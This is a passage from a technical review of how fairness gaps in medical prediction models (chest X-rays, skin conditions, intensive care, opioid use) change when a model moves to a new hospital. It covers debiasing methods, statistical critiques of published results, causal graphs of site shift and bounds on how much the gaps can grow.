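Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if a disease is more common in one group, or looks different in it, features that a model needs for diagnosis will also predict the group. So the probe's success at predicting the group doesn't by itself explain a fairness gap. They agree, however, that ordinary models encode demographic attributes more strongly than accurate prediction requires, and that this excess is worth removing.

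### The cost of fairness in Boston

Debiasing worked well on new patients from the same source. For cardiomegaly, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 points between age groups. Some models trained with GroupDRO or DANN had nearly no gap, at a similar AUROC. ReSample also reduced gaps, though less consistently. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used worst-group AUROC instead of overall AUROC, and when they trained single networks to predict 14 labels at once.

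Differences in disease rates explain only part of these gaps. Yang and colleagues rebalanced the Boston test images so that every combination of age and race had the same share of sick patients. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

AUROC hides one of the costs of debiasing, because a model can rank patients well and still give risks that are too high or too low. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the difference between the predicted risk and the actual share of positive cases. For No Finding, the correlation between the gap in false-positive rate and the gap in calibration error was negative for every attribute: −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race together. The fairer models also had lower F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of sick patients whom a model detects with the share of its positive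 predictions that are correct.)

Parikh and colleagues found the same conflict on the Stanford X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They removed half of the positive images of women to make disease rates differ more between the sexes. They then trained models to give similar representations to men and women with the same label.

| Label | Method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
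| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | Matched within each label | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly | Matched within each label | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The calibration gap here is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk is from the actual disease rate. Debiasing lowered AUROC by only a point and removed most of the gap in error rates. But after debiasing, a doctor who read the scores as risks would be misled by a different amount for men than for women.

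### Accuracy transfers better than fairness

Yang and colleagues next ran the Boston models on the outside images. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, they calculated the correlation across models between AUROC in Boston and AUROC outside, and did the same for the fairness gap.

The correlation for AUROC was high in every case. For the fairness gap, it ranged from 0.98 for effusion by age to −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. In the other eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

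Models can become less fair at a new hospital even when their fairness there correlates strongly with their fairness at the training hospital. Suppose three models have fairness gaps of 2, 6 and 10 points at the training hospital and 12, 16 and 20 points at the new one. The correlation is 1, and choosing the model that was fairest at the training hospital is the right decision, but that model's gap has grown from 2 points to 12.

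The negative correlations also need some caution. The −0.50 correlation has a P value of 0.0044, which implies about 30 data points. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.7, and the result would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for the 16 combinations examined. It is therefore good evidence that fairness did not carry over in this case, but weaker evidence that it reversed.

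Yang and colleagues combined all five outside collections into one test set unless they stated otherwise, although the collections have very different patients. Based on the table above, the NIH collection supplies about 39% of the merged images of patients aged 18–40 but only 1.4% of those of patients aged 80–100. A gap between young and old patients in the merged set is therefore partly a gap between the NIH hospital in Bethesda and the other hospitals.

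In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for differences in AUROC between racial groups. The difference was significant in 40 models when they merged data from all the hospitals, but in none when they analyzed Boston or Stanford alone. They recommend reporting each hospital separately. Yang and colleagues' merged results for race should avoid this problem, because only the Stanford patients had a recorded race.

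The models with the best combinations of AUROC and fairness in Boston (the Pareto front) did not reliably stay on the front elsewhere either. When models predicted cardiomegaly and fairness was measured by race, some were no longer on it outside Boston. Yang and colleagues show this in plots but do not count how many models this affected. They also break down the fairness gap outside Boston into the gap in Boston and the change in each group's error rate, which helps explain the failures.

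### Choosing the model that encodes least

If the smallest fairness gap at the training hospital is an unreliable guide, developers need another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training hospital. They first excluded any model whose overall AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models for each of the 42 settings.

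Each selection rule was scored against an "oracle", which uses the outside data to pick the model with the smallest fairness gap there. A rule's excess gap is the gap of the model it picks minus the gap of the oracle's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model that was fairest in Boston has a gap of 12 points at Stanford, the model that encodes the least demographic information has a gap of 7, and the best available model has a gap of 5. The two rules then have excess gaps of 7 and 2 points.

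Yang and colleagues found a smaller average excess gap when they chose the model whose representation was least useful for predicting the sensitive attribute than when they chose the model that was fairest in Boston. This was true whether they measured the probe's success by accuracy or by AUROC. They also compared training methods by taking the fairest Boston model from each, and DANN had the smallest average excess gap. They conclude that removing demographic information may be the key to models that stay both fair and accurate at new sites.

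The rule is more moderate than that conclusion suggests. It selects the model that encodes the attribute least among those that are still accurate, so the selected model may still encode some of it. Parikh and colleagues similarly recommend limiting encoding to the lowest level that preserves accurate and fair prediction. None of the methods they tested removed all demographic information, and they suspect that adversarial methods helped in earlier studies partly because those methods removed only some of it.

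DANN's success is a little puzzling given the theory of Parikh and colleagues. They show that if only disease rates change, representations that match across patient groups within each label will still match at the new hospital. If the representations match only overall, as DANN's are trained to do, the new mix of sick and healthy patients in each group breaks the match.

They confirmed this by training models on data in which the groups had equal rates of the positive label, then testing on data with increasingly unequal rates. With representations matched overall, the demographic-parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With representations matched within each label, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03.

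DANN is designed to match the groups overall, while CDANN is designed to match them within each label as well. If only disease rates had changed between hospitals, CDANN should have had the advantage on error rates. But Yang and colleagues also found statistically significant differences in the images between sites. The difference between the two methods may also have been mostly chance.

### P values that depend on the number of resamples

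Yang and colleagues report extremely small P values for these comparisons, such as 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for choosing by the probe's accuracy rather than by the gap in Boston, and 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training. They used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two sets of values by how often a value from one set exceeds a value from the other.

Such a test on the 42 settings could not have produced P values this small. Even if all 42 values for one option were better than all 42 for the other, the exact P value would be about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. Counting the three random seeds separately would give 126 values for each option and lower the minimum to about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁵, which is still far too large.

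The test almost certainly compared bootstrap resamples, although Yang and colleagues do not explicitly say so. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data with replacement and recalculating the result. They drew 1,000 resamples, which is a reasonable way to put an interval around an average. But it is a mistake to treat the 1,000 results as independent observations, because the number of resamples can be increased without adding any patients.

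A P value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ from 1,000 resamples per option implies that the better option had the better result in about 76% of random pairings. The same 76% would give a P value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ with 100 resamples per option and below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ with 10,000.

The share of pairings won is a more useful figure, and subtracting it from 1 gives a rough P value that does not depend on the number of resamples:

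| Comparison | Reported P value | Pairings won by the better option | Rough one-tailed P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest probe accuracy against smallest gap in Boston | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% | 0.24 |
| Lowest probe AUROC against smallest gap in Boston | 1.95 × 10⁻¹² | 59% | 0.41 |
| DANN against ordinary training | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% | 0.20 |

None of these would normally count as significant. However, the rough P values treat the two options as independent, even though both were tested on the same outside images. Comparing the options within each setting might show clearer differences, but that would require the results for all 42 settings. The study's text gives no average gap in percentage points, so it is also hard to tell whether the improvements are large enough to matter to patients.

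The two ways of measuring the probe's success should be nearly interchangeable, but the advantage is much clearer with accuracy than with the other measure. That is a reason to be cautious about the result, because accuracy is the cruder measure of encoding. In Boston, 61% of the images came from white patients, so a probe that always guessed "white" would be right 61% of the time without learning anything.

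It also matters whether resampling is done by patient or by image. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, a test that treated images as independent still found a significant difference in false-positive rate 52% of the time. A test that resampled whole patients did so 5.2% of the time, about as often as it should. Yang and colleagues describe drawing samples equal in size to the original dataset but do not mention keeping each patient's images together. If they resampled individual images, their intervals are too narrow.

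### Thresholds and very small groups

A false-negative rate depends on the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 score, chosen "separately for each dataset". Taken literally, this means they reset the threshold on the outside data, using the outside labels.

A hospital that adopts a model without labelling its own images would have to keep the original threshold. The gap might then be quite different, because the F1 threshold depends on how common the disease is, and effusion appears in 38.6% of the Stanford images but only 5.9% of the Spanish ones. The results describe models with thresholds adjusted to each new collection, which probably makes them look better than they would with a fixed threshold.

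Some of the 42 settings also contain very few sick patients. Pneumothorax appears in 0.7% of the 6,354 Vietnamese images, or about 44. If it is equally common at every age, only about two of those images show patients aged 80–100. The false-negative rate for that age group can then be only 0%, 50% or 100%, but this setting counts as much in the average as one based on thousands of Stanford images. Such noise favors the oracle, which can pick whichever model happened to get those two images right. Every rule then looks worse by comparison, and real differences between the rules are harder to see.

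### Why MEDFAIR reached a different answer

MEDFAIR, the benchmark of eleven training methods, found no method significantly better than ordinary training on new data. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer:

| | MEDFAIR | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main fairness measures | AUROC gap and worst-group AUROC | Gap in false-negative or false-positive rate |
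| Threshold | Not needed | Chosen separately for each dataset |
| Adversarial methods | LAFTR, CFair, LNL | DANN, CDANN |
| Comparisons on new sources | 8 | 42 |
| What the test ranked | Methods, within each comparison | Almost certainly, bootstrap resamples |

MEDFAIR's test was too weak to show that any method beat ordinary training, while almost any difference would be significant in the other study's test on 1,000 resamples. So the studies don't really contradict each other, and neither settles whether debiasing helps at a new site.

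The choice between AUROC and error rates could also produce different answers from the same models. Lotfinia and colleagues built theirs by training simple classifiers on the features of nine public networks, with one threshold for all patients. Within each hospital, they compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest values:

| | Boston | Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
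| Models with a significant difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false-positive rate (points) | 12 | 6 |

A model that gives one group higher scores overall may rank the patients within each group equally well, but more patients from the higher-scoring group will cross a shared threshold, whether they are sick or healthy. In Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed illnesses in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. A debiasing method that brought the groups' scores closer together could narrow the gap in error rates but leave the AUROC gap almost unchanged.

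Small sample sizes may partly explain the lack of significant AUROC differences. In Boston, the median difference was 0.060, and a typical model needed a difference of about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. Within hospitals, however, age groups differed significantly in AUROC in 64 of the 117 models, so for age the choice of threshold is often not the only problem.

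### Death in intensive care

Hospital records show a similar contrast between accuracy and fairness, though the evidence covers only models trained without debiasing. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, studied 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals. They trained logistic regression models to predict death in hospital from age, 12 physiological measurements and whether the patient was admitted for planned surgery. They then tested how the models transferred among the ten hospitals with the most stays, using 1,631 stays from each, and among four US regions, using 5,000 stays from each.

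Their fairness gap compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The table gives the median, with the range of the middle half of the results in brackets.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778–0.832) | 0.804 (0.795–0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725–0.983) | 0.968 (0.904–1.018) |
| Gap in false-negative rate (points) | 9.3 (4.6–16.8) | 4.0 (1.8–7.4) |
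| Gap in calibration slope | 0.159 (0.076–0.293) | 0.104 (0.050–0.167) |

(A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the model's high risks are too high and its low risks too low.)

AUROC varied fairly little between hospitals, but the top of the fairness gap's middle range was more than three times the bottom. Some transfers were worse for minority patients and others for the majority. Singh and colleagues found that variation in AUROC and calibration did not capture the variation in fairness, and they recommend checking fairness separately.

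Sampling noise probably accounts for some of this spread. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At the death rates typical of the whole collection (4% to 9%), perhaps three to seven of them died, and the false-negative rate depends entirely on those few. Pooling hospitals into regions made the gap smaller, but it also made the samples larger, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was real. As with the X-rays, the threshold depended on local information, because Singh and colleagues set it to the test hospital's death rate.

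### Opioid use after surgery

A model can also look fair at the training hospital because there is too little data there to reveal a gap. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, tested a model trained at Stanford to predict which surgical patients would still be receiving opioids three to six months later. The test used 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for former members of the military. Of these patients, 34.3% were still receiving opioids, compared with 14.7% at Stanford.

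AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. At Stanford, the model did about equally well for every group. Among the veterans, it did slightly worse for Hispanic patients than for others (0.68 against 0.70). The largest difference was between patients who had taken opioids before surgery and those who had not (0.63 against 0.68).

The Stanford test used 8,301 patients, so its margins of error were roughly seven times as wide as those for the veterans. It could easily have missed a gap of 0.02 between ethnic groups. The study is therefore stronger evidence that small gaps existed at the second site than that they were absent at Stanford.

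Naderalvojoud and colleagues also measured net benefit, which counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones. For n patients and a threshold probability t, it is:

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A doctor who would act on a 20% risk has a threshold of t = 0.2 and accepts up to four false alarms for each correct one. At Stanford, using the model was better than treating everyone at thresholds from about 0.1 to 0.5. Among the veterans, this range was about 0.2 to 0.6.

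The largest change was among patients who had already taken opioids. For them, the threshold at which treating everyone stops being worthwhile rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The rise reflects the patients more than the model, because treating everyone has zero net benefit when the threshold equals the share of patients with the outcome. But a threshold that suited these patients at Stanford would be a poor choice for the veterans, even if the model ranked patients equally well in both groups.

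Retraining on local data from the veterans' records raised AUROC substantially, to 0.82, but the model still performed differently for patients with and without earlier opioid use.

### Predicting when illness will strike

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, studied prognosis rather than diagnosis, using models that predict the time until an event such as death. Their benchmark, FairTTE, uses the Boston X-rays to predict death in hospital, brain scans to predict Alzheimer's disease, and photographs of the eye to predict late-stage macular degeneration, which damages central vision. They trained more than 20,000 models and compared five fairness methods with an ordinary model called DeepHit.

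The fairness gap was the difference between groups in the C-index, an accuracy measure that gives the probability that a model correctly ranks which of two patients will have the event sooner. On new patients from the same sources, the fairness methods tended to narrow large gaps but could widen small ones. For macular degeneration by race, DeepHit's gap was 11.1 points, and a method that focuses on the worst-served patients cut it by 37%. For the same disease by sex, a method that makes the groups' representations alike widened a gap of 1.3 points by 23%.

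Pham and colleagues found no method significantly better than DeepHit overall, using the same pair of tests as MEDFAIR on eight combinations of dataset and attribute. With six methods, including DeepHit, average ranks must differ by about 2.7 to be significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

They then simulated a distribution shift by corrupting the data for only one group. They added noise to the images or the event times, or altered the records of whether the event had happened before observation ended. This resembles biased records at the training site more than a move to another hospital. Noisy images reduced accuracy on every measure, while altered event records mainly made the models worse at ranking patients.

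Pham and colleagues conclude that fairness becomes harder to maintain under distribution shift, but in their results some gaps widened and others narrowed. In some cases, noise in one group's data harmed the other group even more, and the gap closed because the model had become worse for both.

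## Why does a change of site undo fairness?

When a classifier moves to another hospital, its parameters stay the same, but the patients, disease rates and images can all differ. Each difference affects each fairness measure differently. A causal graph helps identify which differences are harmless and which can reopen a gap that training had closed.

### Adding the site to a causal graph

Schrouff and colleagues start from a causal graph, as counterfactual methods do. For diagnosis from an image, the graph has three arrows. The sensitive attribute A affects the disease Y, because some conditions are more common in older people. A also affects the image X, because men's skin is hairier on average than women's. And Y affects X, because the disease causes the signs visible in the image.

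They then add a variable S for the site, which is 0 at the training hospital and 1 at the new one. An arrow from S to another variable means that this variable may behave differently at the new site, even among patients who are alike in everything else that causes it:

- **S → A** is a demographic shift, a different mix of patients.
- **S → Y** is a label shift, a different disease rate among patients of the same group.
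- **S → X** is a covariate shift, different images from patients of the same group with the same disease.

A hospital may have more heart disease simply because it has more old patients. If 80-year-olds there are as likely to be ill as 80-year-olds anywhere else, the arrow S → A explains the difference, and S → Y is not needed.

### When a fairness gap stays the same

Let V stand for the inputs that the model uses, and let ⟂ mean "is independent of". Schrouff and colleagues list a condition for each of the two main fairness measures:

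- The demographic-parity gap stays the same if V ⟂ S | A.
- The equalized-odds gap stays the same if V ⟂ S | Y, A.

Under the first condition, the inputs from each group have the same distribution at both sites. The classifier is a fixed function of those inputs, so it must flag the same share of the group at both. Under the second condition, the distributions match separately for the sick and the healthy members of each group. If sick women's X-rays have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier detects the same share of sick women at both.

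Whether a condition holds depends on the arrows. For a model that diagnoses from the image alone, the results are:

| Only arrow from S | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S → A | Same | Same |
| S → Y | Can change | Same |
| S → X | Can change | Can change |

A change in the mix of patients does not affect demographic parity or equalized odds, because both are calculated separately for each group. A change in disease rates within a group affects demographic parity but not equalized odds. A change in the images can affect both.

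The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a worse scanner lowered the detection rate by ten points in every group, the second condition would fail, but the gap would stay the same.

The results also depend on the direction of cause and effect. In many risk predictions, the inputs cause the outcome. In an invented example, half of the patients in each of two groups have high blood pressure, and a model flags exactly those patients as likely to have a stroke. At the first hospital, 20% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke, compared with 5% of the rest, so the model flags 80% of those who go on to have one. At the second hospital, the risk for group 2 is 20% regardless of blood pressure. The model still flags half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But it now flags only 50% of the stroke patients in group 2, 30 points fewer than in group 1. Here S → Y preserves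 demographic parity and breaks equalized odds, the reverse of its effect on diagnosis.

### An example with a changed disease rate

Suppose that a test detects 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones, in both of two groups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, write the share of a group that such a test flags as

flagged share = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

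Here π is the group's disease rate, TPR is the true-positive rate (90%) and FPR is the false-positive rate (20%). At the first hospital, 20% of each group is sick, so the test flags 34% of each group (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%).

At the second hospital, the disease rate in group 2 is 50%, and nothing else differs. The test now flags 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of group 2 and still flags 34% of group 1, so the demographic-parity gap rises from 0 to 21 points. Equalized odds still holds, because the test detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy in both groups.

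Now suppose group 2 also has poorer images at the second hospital, perhaps because its patients mostly attend a clinic with an old scanner. The test detects only 75% of the sick patients in group 2 and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy ones. Equalized odds fails too, because the two groups' true-positive rates differ by 15 percentage points and their false-positive rates by 10.

| At the second hospital | Group 1 | Group 2, same image quality | Group 2, poorer images |
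| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease rate (%) | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Sick patients detected (%) | 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged (%) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All patients flagged (%) | 34 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Flagged patients who are sick (%) | 53 | 82 | 71 |
| Correct predictions (%) | 82 | 85 | 72.5 |

The poorer images shrink the demographic-parity gap from 21 points to 18.5, even though they make the test worse for group 2 and no better for group 1. A difference in disease rates can also create a small gap in accuracy (3 points in the last row) when the test works equally well for both groups.

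Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of disease rates only in special cases. One is a useless classifier, which flags the sick and the healthy at the same rate. The other is a coincidence in which the changes cancel out:

(change in π₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁) = (change in π₂) × (TPR₂ − FPR₂)

In the example, the changes would cancel if the disease rate rose to 50% in both groups. The difference TPR − FPR measures how well the test separates the sick from the healthy, so the same change in disease rates moves a better test further from demographic parity.

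Equalized odds is safer, but only if sick patients look the same at both sites. A yes-or-no label can hide differences in disease severity, which Parikh and colleagues point out may vary between groups with the same label. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. If 80% of the sick patients in a group have severe disease, the test detects 90% of them. If only 40% do, it detects 80%. A hospital that sees more mild cases in one group could therefore have a 10-point gap in detection between groups, even with the same test.

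### Testing for each arrow

Comparing two hospitals' averages cannot show which variables the change of site affects directly, because a change in one variable also changes the variables that depend on it. Yang and colleagues, for example, found significant differences in disease rates and images between their chest X-ray collections. But they compared each group's images without separating the sick from the healthy, so the images could differ only because the disease rates did.

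Schrouff and colleagues designed a test that isolates each arrow. It asks whether a variable differs between sites after adjustment for its causes:

1. Train a small classifier to guess the site from the causes of the variable. To test S → Y, for instance, it would use the patient's age and sex.
2. Use its guesses to give more weight to patients of a kind that is rare at their site, so that the causes have the same distribution at both.
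3. Compare the weighted average of the variable at the two sites.
4. Repeat on many resamples of the data, and combine the results into one P value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease affects 10% of young people and 30% of old people everywhere. A hospital where 20% of patients are old has a disease rate of 14%, and one where 40% are old has a rate of 18%. If the test gives young and old patients equal total weight at each hospital, both rates become 20%, so there is no evidence for S → Y.

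An image has too many pixels to test one by one, so Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict the disease from the image and compared its outputs instead. This test would not detect a difference that does not affect those outputs.

They first checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. When they compared random samples from a single source, the tests gave false positives between 2% and 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When they removed some younger acne patients from one sample, the tests correctly detected changes in age and in the acne rate but none in the images.

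These tests are better at finding arrows than at ruling them out, because a small sample can miss a real difference. Their results also depend on the graph the researchers drew. An unrecorded cause, such as income, could produce a difference that looks like a direct effect of the site.

### Skin conditions in four countries

Schrouff and colleagues ran these tests on their skin-condition classifier and found that all three arrows contributed to the wider age gap in Colombia, which was 12.86 points, compared with 1.05 in the United States. The median age was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data, and three of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency after adjustment for age and sex.

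Accuracy on the model's top three guesses fell for every adult age group, but much more for older patients:

| Age | United States (%) | Colombia (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 88.51 | 81.85 | −6.66 |
| 30–44 | 88.38 | 80.21 | −8.17 |
| 45–64 | 88.89 | 74.68 | −14.21 |
| 65–89 | 87.84 | 68.98 | −18.86 |

Part of this gap could arise because older Colombians have conditions that are harder to recognise. But Schrouff and colleagues also measured accuracy within single conditions, where differences in frequency cannot matter. For one of them, SK/ISK (seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth), accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States. So the changed disease rates are not the whole explanation, although these comparisons included few patients.

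The same classifier did worse on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Its accuracy was 87.52% for the youngest adults and 66.20% for the oldest, a gap of more than 21 points. The tests again found all three arrows, and this time 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. For SK/ISK, the gap between age groups grew from 4 points to almost 32.

Not every gap widened. The largest difference in accuracy between skin-type groups was 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, though few patients had the darkest skin types.

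Adding a second source of training data did not help the Colombian patients much either. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on the US and Australian data together and tested it in Colombia. Counting only the model's first guess, the age gap was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 with the US data alone.

### A fix that failed in another intensive care unit

In the second case study, Schrouff and colleagues tried to remove a fairness gap before the model moved to a new site. They trained a network to predict which intensive care patients would stay for more than three days, using records from their first 24 hours. All the data came from one Boston hospital, so the "new site" was a different kind of unit. The training data came from general medical, surgical and trauma units (17,641 patients), and the new data from two cardiac units (10,442 patients).

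The network's accuracy was about the same in both, at 78.6% and 79.7%. The largest gap between age groups was also about 7 points in both, but the pattern was different:

| Age | Accuracy in general units (%) | Accuracy in cardiac units (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 30–44 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| 45–64 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| 65–89 | 76.6 | 77.2 |

Patients aged 45–64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units, but the model's accuracy for them was above average in the cardiac units. A hospital that looked only at the size of the gap would have concluded that fairness had carried over.

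Schrouff and colleagues then used data from the general units to enforce equalized odds across age groups. In those units, the equalized-odds gap nearly disappeared, and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, however, the fix raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points, probably because it corrected for a pattern of errors in the general units that the cardiac units did not share. A similar fix for demographic parity made little difference in the cardiac units, where the gap was 0.066 before and 0.078 after.

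The tests found that the type of unit affected the patients' age and sex, their treatments, and five of the 30 recorded kinds of earlier illness. The network used the illnesses and treatments as inputs, so neither condition for an unchanged gap held. The tests found no direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. However, a classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart 87.2% of the time from the patients' other records, so few patients were similar enough to compare and the tests were weak.

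Schrouff and colleagues note that the reason for admission is probably the common cause of all these differences. People go to a cardiac unit for heart problems, so patients there differ from patients elsewhere in age, medical history and medication. The network had no access to the reason for admission.

### Why the argument also covers debiasing during training

The fix in the intensive care study adjusted the network's predictions after training. Adversarial and counterfactual methods change the network itself, so the experiment does not test them directly.

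But the reasoning behind the two conditions applies to any classifier that is a fixed function of its inputs, including a network trained against an adversary once training ends. If the network's inputs change in a way that violates a condition, its gap can change too.

As Parikh and colleagues showed, a change in disease rates undoes the matching of whole groups, but not the matching of sick with sick and healthy with healthy. The reason is that the distribution of the representation Z in group a is a mixture:

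P(Z | A = a) = π_a · P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a) · P(Z | Y = 0, A = a)

A new disease rate changes the proportions of the mixture but not its two parts. But matching the parts protects only equalized odds. On Dutch, one of the paper's datasets, models matched this way had an equalized-odds gap of 0.03 but a demographic-parity gap of 0.27.

If the images themselves change, neither kind of matching is guaranteed to hold. A new scanner can alter P(X | Y, A), and with it P(Z | Y, A), in ways that were absent from the adversary's training data. An encoder could still avoid this problem if it happened to ignore everything that differs between the scanners, but an adversary that compares men with women only at the first hospital does not train it to do so.

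The argument implies only that debiasing at one site does not guarantee fairness at another, not that the gap must grow or that a debiased model must do worse than an ordinary one.

### Splitting the new gap into parts

Yang and colleagues offer a way to see where a gap at a new site came from. Their formula needs no causal graph. For two groups and any error rate, it amounts to:

gap at new site = gap at training site + change for group 1 − change for group 2

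Their example is the ordinary "No Finding" model moved from Stanford to Boston. With women as group 1 and men as group 2, the formula gives −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0 points. The published gap in false-positive rate is 3.2 points, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the published figures.

Almost all of the Boston gap therefore came from the unequal effect of the move. The Colombian results follow the same pattern. In the United States, accuracy was 0.67 points higher for the youngest adults than for the oldest. In Colombia, it fell by 6.66 points for the youngest and 18.86 for the oldest, which widened the gap to 0.67 − 6.66 + 18.86 = 12.87 points.

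Across all the diseases and patient groups that Yang and colleagues examined this way, the unequal effect of the move made up a significant part of the gap. They conclude that limiting this effect matters as much as achieving fairness at the training site. Most debiasing methods target only the first term of the formula, which was already close to zero in the Stanford example.

The formula is arithmetic that holds for any numbers, so it shows which group lost more but not why. Women's errors might have risen because the scanner was different, their illnesses were milder, or the decision threshold had moved. Yang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each dataset, so the last explanation is a real possibility.

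### Choosing inputs that do not change

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a causal graph to choose the model's inputs, with the aim to guarantee that fairness will carry over to a new site. The developer draws the graph, including the arrows expected from S, and keeps only inputs that meet the condition for the chosen fairness measure.

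For accuracy, the inputs must also satisfy Y ⟂ S | V, which means that patients with the same inputs have the same chance of illness at both sites. The aim is a model whose accuracy and fairness are both stable under the shifts that the graph allows.

Any guarantee depends on the graph being right, and a developer can check most of the graph only with labelled data from the new site. The method also cannot handle a direct effect of the site on the disease (the arrow S → Y), because no choice of inputs can then make the disease independent of the site.

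Schrouff and colleagues worked out which inputs the method could keep in simple graphs. For diagnosis they required equalized odds, and for risk prediction, where the inputs cause the outcome, demographic parity:

| What the site affects | Usable inputs for diagnosis | Usable inputs for risk prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of patients | X | X and A |
| Inputs | A only | None |
| Labels | None | None |
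| Several at once | None | None |

A diagnosis based on A alone would give every woman of the same age the same answer, whatever her X-ray showed, and a model with no inputs would give everyone the same answer. Real records contain many variables, some of which might be stable, but in the intensive care study the method would have had to discard all of them. The method suits images even less, because a single pixel has no stable meaning that would give a developer a reason to keep it.

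### Limits on how large the gap can grow

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) leave the classifier unchanged and calculate the worst fairness gap that a shift of limited size could cause.

One of their results assumes that disease rates change but that sick and healthy people in each group look the same as before. Equalized odds then stays as it was. For two groups, the demographic-parity gap obeys

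new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ · |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ · |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B₁ and B₂ are the largest changes in disease rate that the developer thinks possible in each group. In the example of the 90% test, group 1's rate did not change and group 2's rose by 30 points. The limit is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 points, exactly the gap that appeared.

The limit allows for the worst direction of change, so it can be too pessimistic. If each group's rate could move by 10 points, the limit would be 14 points. The gap would reach that limit if one group's rate rose to 30% and the other's fell to 10%. If both rose to 30%, there would be no gap.

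Another result covers what Chen and colleagues call covariate shift, in which the inputs become more or less common but patients with the same inputs have the same chance of illness as before. For each kind of input x, let ω(x) be how common it is in a group at the new site, divided by how common it was at the old one. If β is the share of the group that the classifier flagged at the old site, then

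new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √(β(1 − β) · Var(ω))

with one term in the sum for each group. Suppose that the classifier flagged 34% of each group, and that in group 2 half of the patients are of kinds that become 1.5 times as common, while the other half are of kinds that become half as common. Var(ω) is then 0.25, and the limit is about 24 points. The largest possible gap is really 17 points, which would occur if all the flagged patients were of the kinds that became more common.

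Chen and colleagues compared their limits with US census data from 50 states, using classifiers that predicted whether men and women, the two groups, earned more than $50,000 a year. Changes between 2014 and 2018 looked mostly like a change in the share of high earners, and the limit for that case was higher than the real change in the demographic-parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. Differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, for which the demographic-parity limit was useful only for some choices of threshold.

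These limits are harder to apply to medical images. A new scanner may produce images unlike any at the training hospital, and ω(x) then has no finite value. The developer also has to know how large the shift could be, which is hard before seeing the new hospital's data.

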